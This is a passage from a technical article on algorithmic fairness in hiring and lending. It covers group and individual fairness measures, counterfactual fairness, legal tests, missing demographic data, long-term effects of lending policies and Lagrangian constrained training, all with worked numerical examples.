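The only solution is $x=1$ and $y=0$, which is perfect prediction. Approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a program can come close to all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they apply to human recruiters as well.

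The firm therefore has to choose, and the table compares its present decisions with two alternatives. Under equal selection rates, 16 people from A lose their interviews and 16 people from B gain one. Of these, 10 from A and 6 from B are assumed to be qualified. Under equalised odds, the firm interviews eight more unqualified people from B, which takes it over its limit of 230.

| Group A / group B | Present decisions | Equal selection rates | Equalised odds |
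|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 200 / 30 | 184 / 46 | 200 / 38 |
| Qualified people interviewed | 40% / 40% | 37.5% / 50% | 40% / 40% |
| Unqualified people interviewed | 10% / 4.3% | 8.5% / 11.4% | 10% / 10% |
| Interviewees who are qualified | 80% / 80% | 81.5% / 65.2% | 80% / 63.2% |

The last column achieves equality by making worse decisions about group B, which looks pointless. Hardt and colleagues hoped the firm would instead collect better information until its decisions about A were as accurate as those about B. It would have to interview the same 160 qualified people in A, but only 17 unqualified ones instead of 40. But either approach satisfies the formula for equalised odds.

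### Which measures matter

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, both drawn from earlier work. First, a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B. Second, it rules out perfect decisions. If the firm interviewed all 460 qualified applicants and nobody else, it would select 50 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, which parity forbids.

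The second objection is only as strong as the evidence about who is qualified. Demographic parity is the only one of the four measures that doesn't use this evidence, which is an advantage if it comes from the hiring decisions of recruiters who were prejudiced against women. The other three measures would carry over that prejudice. Selective labels are also a problem, because a firm doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done. It can compute selection rates and the share of interviewees who did well, but it can only estimate equal opportunity and equalised odds, which also depend on the people it rejected.

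The right measure may also depend on the stage of the process. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates predictions, which should be free of systematic error about any group, from decisions, which allocate something of value and raise questions of distributive justice. On this view, a firm could insist on calibrated scores and still debate how to allocate interviews. Bothmann and colleagues similarly argue that a model cannot be unfair by itself, because it affects no one until somebody acts on its output.

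Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost none of the statistical measures are necessary for fairness. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly assigned a coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No better prediction is possible, and the program ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair. Suppose the first room happens to have 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins, while the second has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are as follows.

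| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Heads people correctly predicted | 90% | 60% |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |

The program violates all four measures because the first room has clearer cases than the second, even though heads are equally common in both. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups. He finds this criterion independently plausible because, without it, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group.

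Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, denies that calibration has this special status. A program can be calibrated for men and women but miscalibrated for older and younger people, and a 58-year-old woman belongs to one group of each kind. The statistics don't determine which group her score should be checked against. Checking every possible group doesn't solve the problem, because one of those groups is exactly the people the program is wrong about, so only a perfect program would pass.

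Others object that people aren't much like coins. Hedden himself notes that a room has no history of oppression and doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race and sex affect both how people behave and what their records contain. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that they are relevant to some of the most widely used systems and might even be necessary for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes other proposals, including Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could reasonably have improved it.

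Hedden's argument shows that a gap does not prove unfairness, but Hedden accepts that gaps may be some evidence of bias. Fleisher builds on this, arguing that the measures are best used as evidence whose weight depends on what else is known about the system. In the interview example, the gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of bias because it follows from the different shares of qualified people in the two groups. It is more useful to ask why only 30 per cent of group B counts as qualified, and whether qualification was measured properly.

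### Comparing individuals

All four measures are about averages, so they can hide unfair treatment of particular people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that a program should treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two applicants $x$ and $y$,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d$ is how different the applicants are for the purposes of the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. $M(x)$ gives the chance of each outcome for $x$, and $D$ is how far apart these chances are for the two applicants. If the only outcomes are an interview and a rejection, $D$ is the difference in their chances of an interview.

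*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades, one of whom has a poorer family. If the distance between them is 0.01 but their chances of admission are 0.9 and 0.7, the program breaks the rule, because their chances differ by 0.2, far more than the distance. An ordinary cut-off breaks it too. If a firm is certain to interview the applicant ranked 230th and reject the one ranked 231st, their chances differ by 1, however alike they are. To comply, the firm would have to hold a lottery among applicants near the cut-off.

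Individual fairness leads to equal selection rates only when the groups are similar. The gap in selection rates cannot exceed the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is the average distance within pairs when members of the two groups are paired as closely as possible (splitting people into fractions if the groups differ in size). If that distance is large, the firm may select one group far more often and still satisfy the rule.

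Everything depends on $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, in public and subject to revision, and admit that obtaining it is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Fleisher makes four objections:

- Treating similar people similarly isn't enough, since a college that rejects every applicant does so perfectly.
- If people's judgements of similarity are the basis for $d$, it may inherit their biases, and averaging over more judges does not remove a bias that they share.
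- Someone must decide what is fair before they can decide who is similar. A college might regard a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because of bias in the test and unequal access to coaching. The idea of similarity alone cannot determine whether that is right.
- Some values have no common scale, so no single number can represent how different two people are.

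The first objection has little force if the subject is discrimination, because a college that rejects everyone treats nobody worse than anyone else, though it may treat them all badly. The third is more serious. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, strengthens it by proving that people can manipulate individual fairness in programs that predict scores, and by arguing that some choices of features and distance make it a very weak requirement. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure don't fundamentally conflict. The SAT example supports this, since a distance that allows for unequal schooling would bring the groups' selection rates closer together.

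*Counterfactual fairness* compares each applicant with another version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For an applicant from group B with features $x$, this means

$$P(S_{G \leftarrow A}(U)=1 \mid X=x, G=B) = P(S_{G \leftarrow B}(U)=1 \mid X=x, G=B)$$

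$U$ stands for background factors that nobody observes directly, such as ambition, and the arrow means setting the group to A or B while leaving $U$ unchanged. The firm first estimates a woman's background factors from her résumé. It then changes her sex in a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature affects the others. Finally, it works out what her résumé would have looked like and whether the program would still make the same decision. If she has a 24-month career gap and 18 months of it are due to her being a woman, according to the model, the firm would compare her with a man who has a 6-month gap.

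A decision rule that leaves out the protected attribute can still fail this test. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that uses only the car's colour overcharges them. In a simple linear model, adding race removes the overcharge, because the insurer can then separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

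A program is always counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues also use this idea to avoid the conflict between the other measures. If group B has fewer qualified people because of how society treats its members, the program would instead predict a substitute outcome with that effect removed, which is equally common in both groups. But the program then no longer predicts who can do the job today, which may matter a good deal to an employer.

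The method also needs a causal model that people can agree on. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. For instance, they must decide whether a Black applicant's white counterpart grew up in the same neighbourhood. Different answers lead to different verdicts on the same program, and the firm's records can't show which answer is right.

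### Combined groups

In the earlier example of combined groups, separate checks for sex and race missed the gap between white women, with a selection rate of 41 per cent, and Black women, with 5 per cent. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) captures this gap by subtracting the lowest selection rate among the combined groups from the highest, which gives 36 percentage points here. The same subtraction works for equal opportunity if the selection rates are calculated only for qualified applicants.

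Correcting for one protected attribute can reduce fairness on another. Chen and colleagues applied 11 methods for improving fairness to five standard datasets, adjusting for one protected attribute and then checking another. Fairness on the other attribute got worse in 57.5 per cent of cases on average, and in 88.3 per cent for the worst method.

The difference between the highest and lowest rates can be misleading when the groups are small. If the firm picked its 230 interviewees at random, the highest and lowest rates among the 60 small groups described earlier would usually differ by more than 40 percentage points.

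### How the measures compare with the law

Computer scientists often borrow legal terms for their fairness measures, but none of these measures is equivalent to a legal test. Xiang and Raji note that the technical literature often equates disparate treatment with using a protected attribute, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. The first definition leaves out intent, and the second leaves out the employer's justification.

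| Measure | Closest legal question | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does the rule put one group at a particular disadvantage? (indirect discrimination) | Leaves out the employer's justification |
| Equal opportunity | Does the rule exclude qualified people from one group more often? (indirect) | Assumes that the firm's idea of "qualified" is legitimate |
| Equalised odds | The same | Also requires equal errors about unqualified people, which the law does not |
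| Predictive parity | Does the rule select equally good people from each group? (the justification for indirect discrimination) | Can hold even if a less harmful rule would work as well |
| Individual fairness | Did the employer treat comparable people differently? (direct discrimination) | Applies to any difference in treatment, whatever the reason |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the employer have treated her better if she were a man? (direct) | Also changes the features that her sex affected |

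The last row matters most for career gaps. Counterfactual fairness would probably compare the woman with a man who had a shorter gap, whereas a direct discrimination claim would probably require a man with the same gap. Counterfactual fairness therefore partly overlaps with indirect discrimination, but it does not let the employer justify the rule.

Passing a group test is not a defence against a claim of direct discrimination. A firm that rejects a woman because of her sex has discriminated against her, even if it interviews the same percentage of female and male applicants overall.

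Programmers have also turned the US four-fifths rule into a formula, under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of the other's. The example firm's ratio of 0.6 fails this test. But federal agencies called it a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and the guidelines containing it allowed for exceptions both above and below 80 per cent. If a firm interviews three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but interviewing one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the gap. If it interviews 10 per cent of 50,000 men and 8.5 per cent of 50,000 women, the ratio of 0.85 passes, yet chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is now withdrawing those guidelines, so a program that enforces the 80 per cent figure offers even less legal protection than before.

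### Getting the data

To compare groups, a firm has to know who belongs to them, but firms and researchers often lack this information. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 publications that used 36 datasets. No dataset recorded religion, belief or opinion, and only three recorded disability or health, which none of the experiments used as a protected attribute. Methods that work for race and sex may therefore be untested for other groups that the law protects.

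Data protection law is one reason for the gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European firm can check those more easily. Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what employers can ask about disability.

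The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a further exception, which let providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, process special-category data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The original wording covered companies that build these systems, but not employers that only use them. Before the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the European Commission had proposed extending the exception to users and to systems outside the high-risk category. An employer that buys its software should check the amended wording before relying on the exception.

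Some companies estimate race instead, often from surnames and postcodes, as Meta does for its housing ads. Mistakes in the estimates distort the measured gap. Suppose the example firm's estimates put 10 per cent of group A in B and 20 per cent of group B in A, with the same error rates for applicants it interviews and those it doesn't. The apparent selection rates are then 24.5 per cent for A and 18.3 per cent for B, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.75, so the program looks fairer than it is.

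Systematic errors can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose half of group B live in segregated neighbourhoods and have a selection rate of 10 per cent, while the other half live elsewhere and have a rate of 20 per cent. If the method recognises only the first half as members of B, the apparent rates are 24.4 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, a ratio of 0.41. Checking the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their race would help, provided that the firm compares error rates between those it interviewed and those it rejected, because overall accuracy does not show whether the errors widen or narrow the apparent gap.

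## Fairness when decisions change the future

A rule that treats two groups equally today can leave the disadvantaged group worse off a year from now. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed this for bank loans, where a borrower who defaults has a lower credit score afterward than someone the bank turned away. The measures in the previous section don't capture this because they cover only a single moment. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) calls such measures "static fairness", and they usually rest on the assumption that neither the people nor the system changes.

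### How equal lending can do harm

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the figures that Liu and colleagues used. If the chance of repayment is $p$, the expected change in the score is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

The expected change in score is positive only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. It is +30 points at 80 per cent and −37.5 at 50 per cent. People the bank turns away keep their existing scores.

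The bank has a higher break-even point than the borrower. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on people whose chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. Between 67 and 80 per cent, a loan helps the average borrower but loses the bank money. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, since the bank can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest. Under that assumption, a bank that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score, although it may lend the group too little.

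Equal lending rates can lower it. In this invented example, group A has 800 applicants and group B has 200. One unit of profit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Chance of repayment | People in A | People in B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 560 | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 160 | 40 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 80 | 140 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

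With no fairness rule, the bank lends to everyone in the top row, which is 70 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. B's average score rises by 5.25 points. If the bank has to lend to both groups at the same rate, it profits most by lending to 70 per cent of each, because it earns 280 from A and loses only 130 on B. But 80 of B's 140 loans now go to people who are as likely to default as to repay, and B's average score falls by 8.25 points.

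Liu and colleagues' *outcome curve* plots a group's average change in score against the share of the group that gets a loan. B's curve peaks at 30 per cent, with a gain of 6.75 points. Above 34 per cent, B gains less than it would from a bank with no fairness rule (*relative harm*), and above 48 per cent its average score falls (*active harm*). Equal lending rates therefore lower a group's average score when the common rate is above that group's threshold for active harm. This is more likely when the group is small, since the bank then sets the rate to suit the other group. If each group had 500 people and the proportions in each row stayed the same, the bank would lend to no more than 30 per cent of either group, and B would gain.

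Equal opportunity would do slightly more damage than equal lending rates in this example, because most of the people in B who would repay are in the bottom row. It did better on real data, when Liu and colleagues compared white and Black borrowers using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average Black score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit and the bank was cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

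Neither rule is safer in general. Liu and colleagues found settings where equal lending rates harm the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's scores, because it then lends the group too little to begin with.

### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues followed borrowers for one step. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending problem to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*, using Google Research's simulation software, ML-fairness-gym. The simulator determines whether each borrower repays and adjusts their score accordingly. The researchers compared a bank that maximises profit with one that must also satisfy equal opportunity.

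The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent it too much. That group's credit scores fell further than the other group's, so the gap widened, according to SwissCognitive's *Google's New ML Fairness Gym Has a Clear Mission* (2020). Whether the group was worse off depends partly on whether one counts the extra loans it received as well as its lower scores.

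The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. The documentation for the software, Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, limits such findings to "specific assumptions in simplified dynamic simulations". One common assumption is that people keep applying no matter how the bank treats them. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated applicants who may give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Liu's model leaves out this harm from refusing too many people.

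*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, 2020) found that the same fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on what makes people more or less qualified. For example, lending more to group B makes its members more creditworthy if the loans pay for training, but less creditworthy if easy credit makes them careless.

### Three definitions of long-term fairness

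Researchers have defined fairness over time in several ways, which can disagree about the same policy.

*A limit at every step* requires the gap between groups to stay small in each round. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, write it as

$$|\mu_t^A - \mu_t^B| \le \omega \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\mu_t$ is a group's average benefit in round $t$, such as its lending rate, and $\omega$ is the largest gap allowed.

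*Equal expected return* adds up the benefits over time and compares the totals:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t b_t \,\Big|\, G=A\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t b_t \,\Big|\, G=B\Big]$$

Here $b_t$ is what an applicant receives in round $t$ (say, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is the formula for the return in reinforcement learning, except that it counts the applicants' benefit instead of the bank's.

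*Equal gain in qualification* compares how much people improve. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, call it qualification gain parity and require this gap to be zero:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, x_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, A\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, x_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, B\Big]$$

The function $g$ measures how much a person's qualifications, $x$, change from one round to the next under the policy $\pi$. In the lending example, $g$ could be the change in credit score.

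A policy can satisfy the limit at every step and still fail the other two criteria. If the limit is 5 percentage points and A's lending rate is always 5 points higher than B's, after 20 rounds the average person in A has had one more loan than the average person in B. Even with no gap in lending rates, qualification gains can differ widely. When the bank in the example lends to 70 per cent of each group, A's average score rises by 36.75 points and B's falls by 8.25.

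A policy can give both groups equal return and still break the limit that applies at each step. Suppose the bank lends to 30 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B in the first round, and reverses the rates in the second. Without discounting, the totals are equal, but the gap is 20 percentage points in each round. Equal totals might be acceptable if the same people apply in both rounds, but they don't help someone in B who is refused in the first round and never applies again.

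Equal gain can hold while the other two fail. If the bank lends to the 60 most creditworthy people in B (30 per cent) and the 103 most creditworthy in A (13 per cent), both groups' average scores rise by about 6.75 points. But to achieve this, the bank turns away 457 people in A who each have a 90 per cent chance of repaying.

Equal gain also preserves any initial difference between the groups. If A begins with an average score of 650 and B with 600, and both gain 10 points, they are still 50 points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version, which adds the initial difference to the gap. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) instead limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions.

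### Where a gap in qualification gain comes from

A gap in qualification gain doesn't prove that the lending policy caused it. A's scores might have risen faster even if the bank had lent to nobody. Lear and Zhang separate the causes by comparing the real policy with two imaginary ones. The first, $\pi_0$, refuses everyone. Under the second, $\pi^{PS}$, people move between states as they would under the real policy, but each round counts only the gain they would have made in that round without a loan. If $V$ is a group's expected total gain, then

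$$V_\pi = \underbrace{(V_\pi - V_{\pi^{PS}})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(V_{\pi^{PS}} - V_{\pi_0})}_{\text{delayed}} + \underbrace{V_{\pi_0}}_{\text{spurious}}$$

Subtracting B's figure from A's for each part splits the gap in the same way.

An invented two-year example shows what each part measures. Without a loan, people with good credit gain 10 points a year, perhaps because they have steadier jobs, and everybody else gains nothing. At the start, 80 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B have good credit. Each year the bank lends to half of A and a fifth of B, and a loan immediately adds 20 points on average. By the second year, the first year's loans have given good credit to another 5 per cent of A and 15 per cent of B.

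| Part of the average gain | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: two years with no loans | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Direct: the immediate effect of the loans | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Delayed: extra growth in the second year | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Total | 36.5 | 17.5 | 19 |

The bank's lending decisions account for 11 of the 19 points. The delayed part favours B, because more people there had room to move up, but it is too small to make much difference in two years.

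The split also links long-term fairness to a rule for individual decisions. *Benefit fairness* requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. If both groups have the same mix of people who would gain a lot and people who would gain little, this rule reduces the direct gap to zero. If more people in A would gain, a direct gap remains even though the bank treats similar people alike.

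Lear and Zhang tested the idea in D'Amour's lending simulator, with repayment chances estimated from two sets of real loan records. Their training methods produced smaller gaps in qualification gain than three existing methods. Training reduced the direct part more than the delayed part. This is unsurprising, since a bank has more control over its own decisions than over what happens to people afterwards. Adding benefit fairness tended to lower the bank's profit.

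### Measuring the gap when some outcomes are missing

Selective labels are a problem for long-term measures too. Valdrighi and colleagues show that ignoring the people a bank refused can make a fairness check worthless. If the bank checks equal opportunity only among people who got a loan, the approval rate is 100 per cent in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero, however many good applicants from B the bank refused.

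Predicting the missing outcomes is the obvious remedy, but it adds a new error. If the bank refuses 80 per cent of B and overestimates the repayment rate of those it refused by 10 percentage points, its estimated repayment rate for B as a whole is 8 points too high. That error could hide a real gap of 8 points. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for two of their three measures, the real gap stays within the limit if the measured gap and the prediction error's contribution to it are both less than half the limit. The third measure, equal opportunity, needs a stricter condition.

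The guarantee requires that people continue to respond to decisions in the same way. It also requires that anyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance under its earlier policies, which means lending to some applicants whose prospects are uncertain. The researchers tested a reinforcement learning method based on these conditions in three simulations, which used real data to set the starting populations and simple rules to model how people changed.

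| Simulation and measure | Gap when ignoring fairness | Gap with three existing constrained methods | Gap with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Bail, equal share of correct decisions | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.05 |
| School admission, equal share of qualified people | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.12 |

The existing methods did so badly in lending because they measured the gap only among people who got loans. In the school simulation, no method reached the target of 0.05, since students' results depended more on where they started than on the admission decisions. The simulated lender began with 1,000 units of money and averaged 1,246 over the run with the new method, compared with 1,625 when it ignored fairness.

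### The price of fairness over time

That cost might shrink if the lender waits long enough. Jabbari and Wang study this using the *price of fairness*, the largest share of its profit that a decision-maker could lose by obeying a fairness limit:

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{best profit within the limit}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right)$$

The maximum is over every possible case $I$, so the price describes the worst case, not a typical one.

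For a single decision, they prove that the share of profit lost to the fairness constraint can approach 100% as the permitted gap in average scores shrinks to zero, even if the groups are almost identical. For example, two groups of 1,000 might match exactly, except that ten people in A are very likely to repay and their counterparts in B are not. Lending to anyone else would lose money and lower that person's score. The bank's only profitable loans would raise A's average and widen the gap. If the bank may not widen the gap at all, it has to give up its whole profit.

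Over many rounds, the bank can afford to lend to people on whom it loses money now but whose scores should rise. They become profitable once they reach the top of the scale, and the early losses are small compared with what the bank earns later. Jabbari and Wang prove that under this *investment policy* the price falls close to zero, provided the limit isn't too strict. The average gap can't disappear entirely if some of it comes from people who never qualify for a loan.

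The proof makes the strong assumptions that everyone the bank invests in is very unlikely to fail and that each success cuts their chance of failure to a third or less. The first fits badly with lending at a loss. If borrowers default 1 per cent of the time, a bank loses money on them only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. With Liu's ratio of four, the people worth investing in would default 20 to 33 per cent of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A second version of the proof drops both assumptions but requires the bank to try each person many times before their score changes.

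The simulation results are more encouraging. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Each person's chance of success rose steadily with their score, which breaks the assumption about failures falling to a third. The investment policy still narrowed the gap, and it earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit or two policies that limited the gap at every step. Jabbari and Wang used real credit scores only in the single-decision experiments.

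*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) presents a related result that doesn't require a long horizon. It examines whether a bank that gives fairness little weight might later regret it. If the bank lends to someone just below its break-even point, the expected loss is tiny. A borrower who repays becomes a profitable customer next time, and the bank can refuse one who defaults. Lending slightly more than seems profitable can therefore pay off after one round.

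They tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the Federal Reserve's credit data. The fairness rule aimed to help the group with the higher refusal rate without refusing more people in the other group. With Liu's 75-point gain for repayment, for every policy that gave fairness a weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1), there was a fairer policy that was at least as good for the bank. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580.

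Under a different rule, which equalised refusal rates partly by refusing more white applicants, the advantage disappeared and the bank did best by ignoring fairness. The advantage also depends on borrowers returning to the same bank. If people whose scores improve take their next loan from a competitor, the first bank has paid for an improvement that earns it nothing, and neither study models this.

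A bank's results can improve even when its borrowers are no better off. In one extreme test by Valdrighi and colleagues, credit scores could fall after a default but never rise. Adding a little fairness made the bank's decisions more accurate because the extra loans had led more Black applicants to default, and refusing them the next time counted as a correct decision.

### The need to know how people respond

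The main objection to long-term measures is that they require a model of how people respond to decisions, and decision-makers rarely have a reliable one. A small change to the model can reverse the conclusion. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's credit score unchanged, whereas the simulation with 500,000 applicants subtracted 50 points. Under the first assumption, a loan is better for the applicant's score than a refusal if the chance of repayment exceeds 67 per cent, and under the second the threshold falls to 44 per cent.

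In the example with 200 people in B, equal lending rates would then lower B's average score by about 23 points, while the profit-maximising bank would lower it by about 40. Equal lending would be better for B, even though the applicants and the loans are the same as before. Liu and colleagues' assumption is defensible for credit scores, because a refusal affects them much less than a default does. It is harder to defend in hiring, where some people stop applying after a rejection.

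One reply is that static measures also depend on an assumption, that decisions change nothing, which is often less plausible than a rough model of their effects. Rough knowledge can also be enough for some purposes. If a bank loses nothing by refusing people, the argument for lending just below the break-even point requires only that repayment raises scores. How much scores rise matters for deciding how much further below that point to lend.

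Another reply, which Gajane and colleagues recommend, is to learn the responses from experience. But this can require making some decisions at random, and few people would accept a court that granted bail at random to collect data.

Existing records are a safer source of data if someone has followed up the people in them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training a model on records that include a measure of how past decisions later affected each person. The model must be as accurate as possible while keeping its own delayed impact within set limits. This method works less well for people unlike those in the records. For example, a bank that has never lent to anyone with a credit score below 600 has no evidence of how a loan would affect such a person.

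A bank may not need either fairness rule if it can model people's responses well enough to tell which rule works best. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could instead choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 60 people in B whose chance of repayment is at least 70 per cent. B's average score would rise by 6.75 points, and the bank's profit would fall from 290 to 270. However, the bank would have to use a lower cut-off for B than for A, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

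## Building fairness into the training objective

Once a bank or employer has chosen a fairness measure, developers can build it into the learning system's training in four main ways. They can limit the gap between groups, subtract a penalty for the gap from the reward, treat performance and fairness as separate objectives, or maximise a *welfare function*, which combines the benefits to all groups into one number.

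### A limit on the gap

A *fairness constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect while it maximises return:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |b_A(\pi) - b_B(\pi)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the decision-maker's expected return under policy $\pi$, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the average benefits to the two groups, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap allowed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number and has no place for a separate limit. The *Lagrangian method* gets round this by putting a price on breaking the limit. Suppose that all that matters about the example firm's policy is $x$, the share of the 230 interview places that go to group B. The firm's performance (an invented formula) is

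$$J(x) = 100 - 200(x - 0.1)^2$$

It peaks at 100 when B gets a tenth of the places, or 23 interviews. The firm adopts the rule $x \ge 0.15$, which means about 35 interviews. The Lagrangian method adds a term for the rule:

$$L(x, \lambda) = J(x) + \lambda(x - 0.15)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is never negative. When $x$ is below 0.15, the added term is negative, so a larger $\lambda$ makes a shortfall more costly. For any given $\lambda$, the best $x$ is where the slope of $L$ is zero:

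$$-400(x - 0.1) + \lambda = 0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 0.1 + \frac{\lambda}{400}$$

The policy just meets the rule when $\lambda = 20$, and performance is then 99.5.

In a real problem nobody has a formula for $J$, so the developer has to find $\lambda$ by trial. Training improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the shortfall, and then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to it (or lowers $\lambda$ if B has more places than the rule requires):

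$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(0.15 - x)\big)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 200, training goes as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | B's share of places | B's interviews | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.125 | 28.8 | 99.88 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.1375 | 31.6 | 99.72 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 0.14375 | 33.1 | 99.62 |
| Eventually | 20 | 0.15 | 34.5 | 99.5 |

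The shortfall halves each time, so the policy breaks the rule in every round before it settles. This harms nobody in a simulator, but if each round were a real hiring round, group B would miss about 23 interviews in total.

A different step size can make this better or worse. A step of 400 happens to reach the answer after one update. With a step of 800, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 40 forever, and the policy breaks the rule every second round. Developers can't calculate the right step in advance without knowing $J$, so they must experiment.

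The final multiplier also shows how much performance the firm would lose if the rule were tightened slightly. At $\lambda = 20$, raising B's minimum share by one percentage point lowers performance by about 0.2 points. A multiplier of zero would mean that the rule does not reduce the firm's performance. If no policy can satisfy the rule, for instance because only 20 people from B applied, the multiplier keeps rising until the firm's performance hardly affects the training objective.

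### Limits on simulated lenders

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, applied fairness constraints to a bank whose decisions affect applicants' later chances of repaying. One of their methods is for a bank that already knows how people respond. Instead of searching for a policy directly, it searches for $d(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that people spend in state $s$ and receive action $a$. The bank's return and each group's benefit are both simple sums over $d$, so the problem becomes a *linear programme*, a type of problem that computers can solve exactly:

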